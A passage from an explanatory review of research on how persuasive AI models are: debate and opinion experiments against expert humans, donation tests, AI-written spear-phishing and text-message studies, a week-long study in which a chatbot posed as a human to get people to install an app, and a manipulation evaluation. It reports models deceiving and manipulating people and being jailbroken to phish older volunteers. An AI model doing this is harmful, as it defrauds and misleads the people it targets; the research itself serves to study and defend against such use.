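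In every condition except the one with the informed GPT-4, including those with human opponents, participants on average moved towards the side they had argued and away from their opponent's. An opponent who strengthens people's resistance is easier to beat than one who leaves their views unchanged. The study also had no group that skipped the debate, so we can't tell how far the informed GPT-4 moved people by itself.

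### Later evidence on tailoring

Larger studies suggest that personalisation has a small effect on opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments found a gain of 0.4 points, with a narrow 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. Some of their methods also used nine demographic and political details, so the models had more personal information than Salvi and colleagues' GPT-4. A study with 150 debates in each main condition would have almost no chance of detecting a 0.4-point gain.

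Lisa Argyle and colleagues found something similar in earlier work with GPT-3. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) reports that the model's texts changed attitudes, but that personalised ones did only modestly better than a well-written generic message. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed, because some studies have found that messages matched to people's personalities or values outperform generic ones.

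Studies may disagree partly because they compare tailored text with different things. Caffier and colleagues compared tailored appeals with both generic appeals and appeals tailored to somebody else. An older, religious, right-leaning man, for example, might see an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. In the first experiment, correctly tailored appeals received a larger share of donations than mismatched ones but did not reliably beat generic ones. A study with only the mismatched comparison could therefore have counted some of the harm done by mismatched appeals as a benefit of tailoring.

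In the second experiment, correctly tailored appeals raised more than generic ones. Mismatched appeals raised about as much as generic ones (11.0% and 11.1% of the bonus), so this time the gap between correctly tailored and mismatched appeals was not just due to mismatching lowering donations. Donations might respond to tailoring more than opinions do, but the evidence is weak because only one of the two experiments found a gain, and participants were dividing just 10 cents.

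All of these studies tailored messages mainly to demographics or opinions, which help a writer choose an argument. Details such as someone's employer or a recent purchase can make a false request look genuine. A small effect from tailoring to demographics or opinions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of using such details.

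## Comparing models with expert persuaders

Most of the human persuaders in those comparisons were amateurs, and some earned the same fee regardless of performance. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with much stronger persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. They released the paper in June 2026 and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* when they revised it in November. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 recipients.

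### The people the models had to beat

The first three experiments measured opinions. Recipients rated their agreement with one of ten British policies, such as raising the state pension age or returning the Parthenon Marbles, on three scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly matched them with a model or a human persuader who was online at the time, without telling them which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. Persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and afterwards everyone rated the policy again.

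The comparison used leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They were told to argue using facts and evidence, the approach that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found most effective in their *Science* experiments.

The researchers recruited four groups of people to compete with the models. The first was 132 random crowd workers, paid on the same terms as the human persuaders in the quiz study. To find better persuaders, they ran a three-week knockout tournament in which 1,154 people tried to persuade others in 9,475 conversations. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

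The third group was 56 competitive debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies that everyone would argue for, based on where they expected to be most persuasive. The last group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

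The best performer in each expert group won £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for every conversation. This bonus averaged a little over £8 and increased with the size of their effect relative to the models'.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect on opinion, in points | Models' lead, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
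| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

The models moved opinion by 12.9 points on average, over one and a half times as much as the elite debaters. Their lead over random laypeople was nearly twice their lead over the debaters, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. The tournament winners did much better than random laypeople, but they had more practice and more to gain, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talent.

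The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, despite having had thousands of conversations. Much of their skill may not carry over to typed arguments about pensions and museums. In the donation experiment, described below, the canvassers had a more familiar task.

### Did anyone beat the models?

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately in the first two experiments, because a group average could mask a few very persuasive individuals. None of the 318 estimates, which cover 275 people, exceeded the models' average in those experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, 4.0 points below that average.

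The method pulls each person's estimate towards the average for their group. This is sensible when people have only about 8 to 25 conversations each, but it also makes an exceptional persuader hard to spot. Without this adjustment, three estimates were above the models' average by enough to pass a standard statistical test. The researchers point out that luck alone would produce about 16 such results, but that assumes every persuader was really as good as the models. People who are really five points behind should produce far fewer. One or two people may therefore have matched the models, although the data can't show who.

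The lead held for all ten policies, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among recipients who were initially fairly opposed to the policy (8.7 points) than among those who were already fairly favourable (3.7 points). This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move.

In the first two experiments, recipients were also slightly less likely to drop out after talking to a model than after talking to a person. That could distort the comparison if, for example, the least persuadable people left. The lead stayed above zero when the researchers recalculated it under the least favourable assumptions about those who dropped out.

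*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that recipients would not have resisted more if they had known they were talking to a machine. Its result concerns messages, so it may not hold for a conversation in which the recipient can question the machine.

### Coaching the debaters

For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had influenced the recipient. They could also look up what the model would have written at any point in those conversations.

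The coaching lengthened their messages by about 10 words (19%) and led them to make about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (54%). Yet their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the improvement could be due to chance.

The models' lead over the debaters fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. Both figures compare the debaters with the models' results in the same experiment. The 4.6 points in the table are the wrong starting figure because they use the models' average across three experiments. Only about half of the narrowing came from the debaters' gain. The rest came from the models, which did slightly worse in the second experiment than in the first.

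The debaters' small gain may not be due to coaching, since the experiment had no comparison group of debaters who returned without it. Eight hours of coaching is also very little for people who had competed for nearly nine years on average. The short course didn't close the gap, but a longer one might do more.

### Holding the models to human speed

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply and averaged 54 words. The models began replying in under a second and averaged 294 words. To test how much speed and length mattered, the second experiment included models that had to match the debaters on both. These models replied after a delay of about 92 seconds and averaged about 51 words.

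Delaying a reply is easy, but models don't reliably keep to a word count. The researchers therefore changed the length they asked for each day, to make up for earlier messages that had been too long or too short:

requested length = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. The formula gives (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words for the second half, which brings the overall average back to 51.

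Making the models slower and briefer removed their whole lead over the coached debaters. The limited models were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones, and the difference between them and the debaters was 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). This is the paper's best evidence on why models outperform expert persuaders, because recipients were equally likely to be keen or stubborn whether or not their model had the limit.

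However, the limit changed both the length of replies and the delay before them, so the result doesn't show which mattered. Waiting a minute and a half for every reply may make a conversation worse, whatever the reply contains. Recipients enjoyed talking to the restricted models less, by 6.4 points out of 100, although these models seemed more human to them.

### Claims, speed and confidence

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed helps the models persuade because it lets them fit in more facts. Unrestricted models made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for restricted ones. Recipients also rated the restricted models lower on argument strength and on how much they had learned, by nearly 12 points on both. Those drops were about twice as large as the drops in ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood.

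Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation between groups in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The researchers put the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

There are only thirteen points, but the relationship is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The method used earlier for the petition correlations gives an approximate interval for R² of 0.67 to 0.97.

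The relationship also appeared among the human groups alone. In December 2025, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher called it an open question why facts made chatbots, but not humans, more persuasive (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The new figures, which come from only a handful of human groups, suggest that people and models may not differ so much in this respect.

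This evidence is correlational because the researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself. The debaters made more claims than random laypeople, but they also had more training, better incentives and time to research the subject. The unrestricted models made more claims than the restricted ones, but they also wrote far more and replied immediately.

Two of the paper's results count against the idea that the number of claims alone explains persuasiveness. Coaching increased the number of claims debaters made by half but did not clearly make them more persuasive. The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than five for the coached debaters (a figure calculated from the published increase), yet the two groups tied on persuasion.

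A statistical comparison that adjusted for the number of claims found no clear difference between humans and models. When it included the restricted models, humans were 1.4 points ahead, with an interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Debaters may therefore persuade more with each claim, perhaps by choosing claims that suit the listener. An experiment that varied only the number of claims, keeping length and speed the same, would test this much better.

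Confident language did not explain the models' lead over the experts, although the quiz study proposed it to explain the models' success there. The effect of the speed limit is further evidence against this explanation, because the limit removed the lead without any instruction to sound less certain. Varying the tone directly would give stronger evidence, since shorter messages also contain fewer confident words.

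Some models made claims that were more accurate on average than those of the human groups, while other models' claims were far less accurate. A recipient who hears 37 claims in a quarter of an hour can't check many of them, so a model's lead over a human expert isn't evidence that its case is sound.

### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment tested whether the lead extended to real donations. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Recipients talked to one of 18 of the firm's canvassers or to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while a control group talked to a model about something unrelated. All of them could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

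The model raised 21.3 pence more per person than the control conversation, and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more than the control. The June version of the paper gave these figures as 17.2 and 6.4 pence. Both versions report the same total numbers of people and conversations, so the change probably comes from the analysis.

The June summary called the model "nearly 3x more effective" than the canvassers, and the revised figures put the ratio slightly above three. This ratio is unstable because it divides by the canvassers' effect, which is small and uncertain. In the June analysis, the interval for that effect ran from zero to 12.8 pence, and a slightly lower estimate would have made the model look many times more effective. The difference in pence is a more stable measure. It was 10.8 in June (interval 6.4 to 15.1) and is 14.7 in the revised figures.

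The June analysis also found that the share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the model, and that its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. The difference in average donation is harder to interpret because people who donate only after talking to the model may differ from those who donate after talking to a canvasser.

The result only appears to conflict with *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, where facts about the issue were the least effective of eight strategies for getting a signature. Claude had instructions to explain what a single donation achieves, such as the help it pays for, which the petition experiments treated as a separate strategy. That strategy did slightly better than facts about the issue. Someone who knows a great deal about child poverty may still not know whether 50 pence would make any difference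 to it.

The two results are therefore compatible, but the donation experiment doesn't show that giving information is what raised the money. It tested one model with one instruction, so there is no other strategy to compare it with. The analysis linking claims to persuasion covers only the experiments on opinions. The donation experiment also didn't include a model slowed to human speed, so nobody knows whether the canvassers would have raised as much as Claude if it had typed as slowly as they did.

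Recipients rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven strategies they were asked about, including the six it had no instructions to use. The largest differences were in making concrete plans to act (15.0 points out of 100) and moving from small agreements to larger ones (12.6). Claude may have used these techniques without instructions, but the ratings don't settle whether it did, because someone who enjoyed a conversation, or has just given money after it, may rate everything about it more highly.

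The model also raised a larger share of the bonus than models did in the petition experiments, where the conversations increased giving by only 4.9% of the bonus. In those experiments the model asked for a signature and the donation was an extra question afterwards, while the Save the Children conversations were about the donation itself. A newer model and a famous charity may also have helped.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reasonably objects that these results, which concern fractions of a pound, may not carry over to ordinary donations. AppcoUK's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each from their own money, whereas the people being persuaded in the experiment were dividing a bonus they had just received. A canvasser's skill may lie largely in overcoming people's reluctance to give that much. The experiment shows that the model was better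 than the canvassers at persuading people to give small amounts from a bonus.

### How long the effects lasted

The November version of the paper added follow-up results. The models' effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later, about 15% of its original size. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, there was no detectable effect on giving.

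The researchers registered plans in advance for the four experiments but not for the follow-up. People who answer another survey months later may also differ from those who don't. Still, the drop is so large that neither problem seems likely to account for all of it.

Some earlier effects lasted better, at least over a shorter period. Linch cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The Hackenburg follow-up started much later than that, so we can't tell from it whether the effect on policy opinions disappeared within days or faded over months.

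The elaboration likelihood model suggests that the decline may have occurred partly because many recipients took the peripheral route. Someone who reads seven replies of nearly 300 words each may come away thinking that there are many good arguments for the policy, but remember few of them by the summer. This is speculative, because the experiments didn't measure how carefully people read.

The decline matters a lot to a campaign that starts months before an election, but much less to someone who wants a single payment. A test of compliance should therefore measure whether people act when the sender wants them to, and treat a later survey as evidence of whether the persuasion lasted.

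### Would the experts have done better in person?

Text chat between strangers may suit a model unusually well, because it rewards typing fast and knowing many facts, and removes the voice, face and physical presence that a canvasser uses. Recipients in these experiments were also paid to stay for the conversation, so the canvassers didn't need their skill at stopping people in the street. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, considers getting attention the harder part of persuasion, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the models' lead has not yet appeared outside studies.

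Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people might be more persuasive by voice, on video or face to face, and the revised title limits their claim to text. But they cite two studies that make a large gain seem less likely. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found in 2021 that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing. Erik Santoro and colleagues found in 2025 that attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

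Text is also a normal way to reach people. The revised paper cites work on campaign volunteers who text voters individually and on the use of WhatsApp in Indian and Brazilian politics. For someone who persuades by message, the experiments' text format is fairly realistic, and a face-to-face comparison would be less relevant.

The two video studies are good evidence against the idea that warmth would have made the experts as persuasive as the model. But they don't address speed, which the paper's evidence suggests is more important. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a debater who spent 95 seconds on a 54-word message could have said more than 200 words in that time. A model wouldn't gain similar speed by speaking aloud, because it would have to speak slowly enough for the listener to follow. At 150 words a minute, its average reply of 294 words would take about two minutes.

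On a telephone call, most of the difference in quantity would therefore disappear. The model would probably still present more facts, as it did when limited to human length, but in that experiment the extra facts gave it no advantage over the coached debaters. For spoken conversation, a tie seems a better guess than a lead of four to six points, although none of these experiments tested speech.

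## Testing requests that would harm the person who complies

Donating to Save the Children harms nobody, so researchers could measure compliance by letting people donate. They can't do the same with fraudulent requests, because anyone who complied with a real one would be defrauded. Experiments on harmful requests therefore substitute a harmless act for the harmful one, and usually recruit people without telling them exactly what the study is about. Both choices affect what the results mean.

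### What researchers can ask people to do

Instead of asking people to give away a password, researchers usually measure whether they click a link to the researchers' own web page. Some also record whether people type anything into a form, without keeping what they typed, and others ask people to install a harmless app. All of these are easier to agree to than the harmful act. For example, someone may click out of curiosity but leave when the page asks for a bank card. The share of people who would have lost money is therefore probably much smaller than the share who clicked.

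People who know that a fake phishing email is coming will look out for it, so researchers ask for consent to something vaguer. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, told volunteers to expect targeted marketing emails, without mentioning phishing or that software would record clicks. Afterwards they explained the study in full to the volunteers and advised them on protecting themselves.

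*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) involved more serious deception. Participants chatted for a week with two partners without knowing that one was a language model. The ethics board allowed this because the risks were no greater than those of ordinary online messaging and the study could not have answered its question without deception. The researchers also had to explain the deception immediately afterwards and give participants the chance to delete their data. They screened volunteers for distress and checked the chats twice a day. They report no harm to anyone, but one participant's comment afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," suggests that a debriefing doesn't necessarily undo the effects of a deception.

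Employers often test their own staff, who don't consent to each test. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent simulated phishing emails to 14,733 employees, who knew that it sometimes ran such exercises but not that researchers were studying them. The company cancelled one planned email, which imitated a fraud where the sender poses as a senior executive, because it caused so much confusion.

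Even a harmless test can have consequences for the people who fail it. Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, worked with a university that enrolled staff in a training course if they entered data on the fake page. Anyone who didn't finish the course could expect an email to their manager.

Workplace tests are more realistic than tests on volunteers, because the email arrives among ordinary work. Volunteers know they are in a study, which may make them more careful, or less careful if they expect emails from strangers and assume that a university has made sure they are safe. A click rate can't show which effect is larger. Comparing click rates between randomly assigned groups is more reliable, since the people in every group signed up on the same terms.

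### Generic, expert and automated emails

Heiding and colleagues ran the best-known of these comparisons in late 2024, with models that companies have since replaced. They recruited 101 people, mainly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. For two groups, software collected public information about each person, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write them an individual email. In one of these two groups, a human could correct the results, and changed the text of 48% of the emails, usually by only a word or two.

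The published percentages imply the counts in this table.

| Group | Email | People who clicked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | One email for everyone, offering a paid workshop | 3 of 26 (12%) | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | One email for everyone, offering research work | 13 of 24 (54%) | 35% to 72% |
| Automated model | An individual email for each person | 14 of 26 (54%) | 35% to 71% |
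| Model with human help | An individual email for each person, with corrections | 14 of 25 (56%) | 37% to 73% |

The intervals are wide because the groups are small. The simplest way to calculate one uses only the share of people who clicked, p, and the size of the group, n:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 54% of 25 people, the square root is about 0.10, which gives 54% plus or minus 20 points, or roughly 34% to 74%. This formula works badly when a small group produces very few clicks. For the generic email, it gives a lower limit below zero. The table uses the statistician Edwin Wilson's method, which avoids this problem.

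Heiding and colleagues conclude that the automated emails performed "on par with human experts". The two rates are nearly identical, but the interval around the difference extends about 26 percentage points in each direction. An experiment of this size could have produced a tie even if the model were much better or much worse than the experts. Narrowing the interval to five points in each direction would take about 770 people in each group.

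The 42-point lead over the generic email is much more certain. Its interval is about 17 to 61 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the study's summary gives the lead as "350% better", and that ratio depends on only three clicks on the generic email. One more click would have made the automated rate 3.5 times the generic rate, and one fewer would have made it seven times the generic rate.

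The reason for the lead is also unclear, because the generic email differed from the others in much more than its author. The researchers started with spam from their own inboxes and toned it down until email programs let it through. The final version asked people to pay $320 for an evening workshop that had begun the previous February. The experts' email offered research work, and its deadline had not yet passed. A student might have ignored the generic email because of the price or the date, however well it was written. A better control email would have made a free and current offer in plain, impersonal language.

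The tasks also differed, since the experts wrote one email to suit students in general and the model wrote to each person about their own work. The experts therefore got the same click rate with much less information. They may have written better while the model made up for it with personal details, or the details may have added little for these recipients. To find out which, researchers would need to have both experts and a model write emails with and without personal information.

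Participants' explanations suggest that personal details helped. About 40% of those who answered in the two model groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group and nobody in the generic group. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an older study in which using information about recipients' social networks raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. That gap is larger than the one between the generic and automated emails, so personalisation could account for much of the model's lead.

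A mistake in the experts' emails complicates the comparison further. In 11 of the 24, the link covered 25 more words than the researchers had intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13. The difference could easily be due to chance, but if the longer link attracted clicks, the experts' emails would have drawn fewer clicks without the mistake.

Some participants may never have seen their email. Only 60 of the 101 claimed their reward or clicked within a week, including 44 who clicked, so Heiding and colleagues suggest that the true click rates could be higher. They may be right, but dividing the clicks by these 60 active participants would exaggerate the rates, because everyone who clicked within the week was counted as active.

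### Giving people and models the same brief

Bethany and colleagues matched their emails much more closely. They gave the same written brief to GPT-4 and a communications professional, then lightly edited the professional's emails to match the model's in sender, subject, personalisation and urgency. The university sent the emails to 9,129 employees, bypassing its own spam filters. The emails covered three situations: a request from a supervisor, an announcement about a solar eclipse and a job offer from an unknown colleague.

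Overall, the model's emails were as effective as the professional's, and the one about the eclipse did significantly better. This is stronger evidence than the earlier tie among 50 people, because far more people took part and the two kinds of email were more alike. But although the study had thousands of recipients, it had only one human writer and three situations. The eclipse result may reflect one good email or one poor one, and another professional might have done better or worse. A larger study would need more writers and more emails, as well as more recipients.

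Researchers have studied text messages less. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, avoided sending live messages. In the version published in August 2026, 25 people who had supplied personal details each received 12 printed text messages written for them, six by GPT-4 and six by students. They ranked the messages by how likely they would be to click and marked the point above which they would click. The researchers did not tell them at first that the messages were simulated phishing.

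Participants said they would click on 28.0% of the model's messages and 21.3% of the students'. The interval around the difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favour to 16.3 points in the model's, so we can't tell from the pilot which was more effective. The model and the students had the same information, and each participant judged messages from both, so differences between participants don't affect the comparison.

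The human benchmark was weak, however. The students had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages for extra course credit. But the researchers probably helped the students by discarding about a third of their messages as unusable while choosing the model's at random. Participants were also more willing to click on longer messages. The model's estimated advantage shrank once the researchers allowed for length and topic, though the pilot was too small to show whether length explains the advantage.

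### Older volunteers

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test run with Reuters journalists on 108 older volunteers in California. The volunteers had agreed to join a study of behaviour and email. Each received one to three messages written by chatbots, and anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study.

Twelve people (11%) clicked, with an interval of about 6% to 18%. There were no human-written emails for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether chatbots make phishing more effective. The reporters had picked the nine of several dozen emails that seemed most likely to deceive, which may have raised the rate, as Reuters acknowledges. Heiding and Lermen point out that the volunteers may have been unusually cautious, which would have lowered it.

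The click rate also depends on whether it counts people or emails. The researchers sent 268 emails, and only 4.5% of them drew a click, while 11% of the volunteers clicked. Reuters mentions that 5.8% of the simulated phishing emails that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent to their staff were successful. That figure counts emails, so the 4.5% rate is the one to compare it with. By that measure, the older volunteers clicked slightly less often than the employees, but the comparison is loose because the two groups received different emails in different settings.

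The results can't be used to rank the chatbots either. Meta AI's emails drew eight clicks from 91 attempts, while ChatGPT's drew none from 33. Heiding and Lermen describe Meta's models as the most successful, but Reuters says the study was not meant to compare chatbots. If every attempt had the same 4.5% chance of a click, 33 attempts would draw none about 22% of the time, so chance could explain ChatGPT's result. The five chatbots also produced only nine different emails between them, so any difference could come from the offers in those emails.

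Rates among older people vary so much between simulations that a single rate says little about older people in general. *When Trust Overrides Caution* tested tailored messages on 20 adults aged 18 to 25 and 21 aged 65 or over. In the older group, 90% entered personal information on a fake website. That is about eight times the click rate among the Californian volunteers, even though entering information is a more serious step than clicking. The younger group's rate was 65%, but with so few people the difference between the age groups could be due to chance. The difference between the two studies is far too large to be due to chance, so the messages, the setting or the recruitment must have had a large effect.

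### Matching the request to the recipient

*Age-Related Vulnerabilities to Social-Engineering Attacks*, by Oliveira, Rocha and colleagues, describes an experiment that systematically varied the kind of appeal. Every day for 21 days, 100 adults aged 18 to 37 and 58 aged 62 to 89 received a simulated spear-phishing email, while a browser add-on recorded which websites they visited. The researchers balanced the emails across areas of life and principles of influence so that no age group received more of one kind than another.

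According to TED's *Why we fall for phishing emails and how we can protect ourselves*, scarcity worked better on the younger adults and reciprocity on the older ones. A test that used only limited-time offers might therefore make younger people look more vulnerable, while one that used only favours might do the same for older people. The choice of appeal can also skew a comparison between a model and a person. If only the model happens to choose an appeal that suits the recipients, it will do better even if both write equally well.

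Topic also made a difference in the text-message pilot. Participants said they would click on 38% of the messages about their jobs, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those about something they had posted on social media. All of these messages were personal, so the effect of personalisation depends on which detail is used. The messages about jobs may have done better because people are used to getting requests at work from senders they barely know.

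The experts in the first comparison may have benefited from a similar fit. Their email included little about any individual, but many students want research work. In *Phishing risks in a university student community* (2020), 138 students received fake emails of three kinds over several months in 2017: generic, tailored to students and aimed at the individual. This design could help to separate the effect of general relevance from that of individual detail. A study that combined these levels with different authors would show whether a model's advantage depends on how much information it has about the recipient.

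Repeated attempts also raise the share of people who click at least once. TED reports that 43% of people in the 21-day experiment clicked at least once and 11.9% more than once. If everyone received 21 emails, the click rate per email could be as low as 2.6%. Anyone comparing studies has to check how many attempts each person received.

Participants in the same experiment also read 21 other phishing emails and rated how likely they were to click on each. Their ratings were low, given that almost half of them had just fallen for one, and older adults were less aware of their own vulnerability. Stated intentions usually overstate behaviour, but with fraud they may understate it, because hardly anybody intends to be deceived.

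### Asking people to judge the messages

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had models write spear-phishing emails based on people's public Instagram posts. They considered it too ethically problematic to test the emails on those people, so they recruited 70 strangers to rate a selection of them from screenshots. Half of the raters saw three of the models' emails, and the other half saw three real phishing emails. Everyone also saw two harmless emails.

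The raters gave the models' emails an average suspicion score of 2.75 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the real phishing emails 4.44. The harmless emails scored 3.11 in the first group and 2.83 in the second. People who saw the models' emails therefore rated them slightly less suspicious, on average, than the harmless emails.

The real phishing emails were an easy standard to beat. They came from a database of reported phishing, which is less likely to include emails that fool everyone. The harmless emails came from the archives of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. The raters may have scored them near the middle of the scale because old office correspondence can seem odd to a stranger.

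A stranger also can't judge whether a personal detail is correct. The models typically put 17 to 50 names of people, places, organisations and so on into an email, and invented most of them. Only one or two details came from the person's own posts. The real person might notice an invented friend immediately, or might trust the whole email because of one accurate detail. The ratings don't show which would happen more often.

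Research on age gives another reason not to treat ratings as a substitute for behaviour. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* reports that experiments with simulated emails consistently find older people more vulnerable. Studies that ask people to rate or sort emails have mixed results, and in one of them older participants were better at spotting phishing. If such tasks can't reliably predict which people will click, they may also fail to predict which messages people will click on.

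### A week of conversation

A romance-baiting scam depends on trust that builds over weeks, so a single email is a poor model of it. Gressel and colleagues tested a shortened, deliberately platonic version. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to text with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. One partner was a person and the other was a system built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and instructed to pass as human.

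On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The model succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%, or about 10 and 4 of the 22 people in the analysis. The intervals are 27% to 65% for the model and 7% to 39% for the human partners.

Overlapping intervals don't settle whether one partner got more compliance than the other, because the same people dealt with both. The right test leaves out everyone who complied with both partners or with neither, since they don't favour either one. The p-value is how often a fair coin would split the remaining people at least as unevenly as they actually split. It depends on how many people installed both apps, which the researchers don't report, so the table gives the p-value for every possible number.

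| Installed both apps | Only the model's app | Only the human's app | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence that chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference in compliance meets that threshold only if everyone who complied with the human partner also complied with the model. Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but the p-value of 0.007 in their summary is for their measure of trust. The compliance data favour the model but don't rule out equal compliance with both partners. A study twice the size with the same percentages would have met the threshold regardless of how many people complied with both.

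The evidence on trust is stronger. Participants rated the model higher on emotional trust and on feeling connected, and both differences are unlikely to be due to chance. They also rated it higher on reliability and on a separate measure of online trust, but those differences were less certain. It is unclear whether the extra trust caused the extra installations, because the two requests weren't identical. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons for asking. Some participants may have had more use for the productivity app. Swapping the apps for half of the participants would have controlled for this.

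The partners had also introduced themselves as part of the study team. Participants could reasonably have thought that installing the app was one of the study's tasks, or that the university had checked it. This should have affected responses to both partners, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes 46% a poor estimate of how many people would install an app for a stranger.

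Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 withdrew. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to the time required or a lack of interest, but the conversations themselves may have caused the lack of interest. If all 10 had stayed and refused both requests, the compliance rates would have been 31% and about 13%. The p-values would have been the same, because the test excludes people who refuse both requests.

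The human partners were recruits from the university with six hours of training, not experienced fraudsters, and they did the chatting as part of their normal work. The researchers acknowledge that real scammers might do better. The model also had the advantage of being able to reply throughout the day and restart conversations that had gone quiet. Participants sent it between 70% and 80% of all their messages. In the debate experiments, limiting the speed and length of a model's replies removed its lead over the champion debaters. A similar limit here would help show whether participants trusted the model because of what it wrote or because it was nearly always available.

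It is also uncertain how well the deception held. Some participants had doubts during the week, though nearly all of them decided their partner was human. After learning that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, because odd moments look like obvious clues once people know about the deception. That is plausible, but some participants may have had stronger suspicions than they admitted. Asking them partway through would have given a better answer, but it would also have made them suspicious.

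## Scoring manipulation as well as success

A compliance rate counts everyone who did what they were asked, regardless of why. Suppose two appeals each bring in 150 extra donors per 1,000 recipients, but one cites an audited cost per mosquito net and the other uses an invented deadline. Their added compliance is identical, although only the first is honest. The rate also misses manipulation that fails, since a message full of false urgency that nobody acts on gets the same rate as one that nobody opens.

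Some evaluators therefore measure efficacy, which is how far a model changes what people believe or do, separately from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured both for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They also had a practical reason to do this, because counting tactics requires only the model's text. If tactics predicted success, a developer could estimate a model's effect on people before releasing it.

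### How the DeepMind study worked

Akbulut and colleagues build on El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation. They use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably because they regard bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning as harmful in itself. An experiment can't use the EU AI Act's standard of significant harm, because causing participants such harm would be unethical.

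The study consisted of nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. It had 10,101 participants: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments it was about a national issue, such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between a strong supplement with side effects and a gentler one. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

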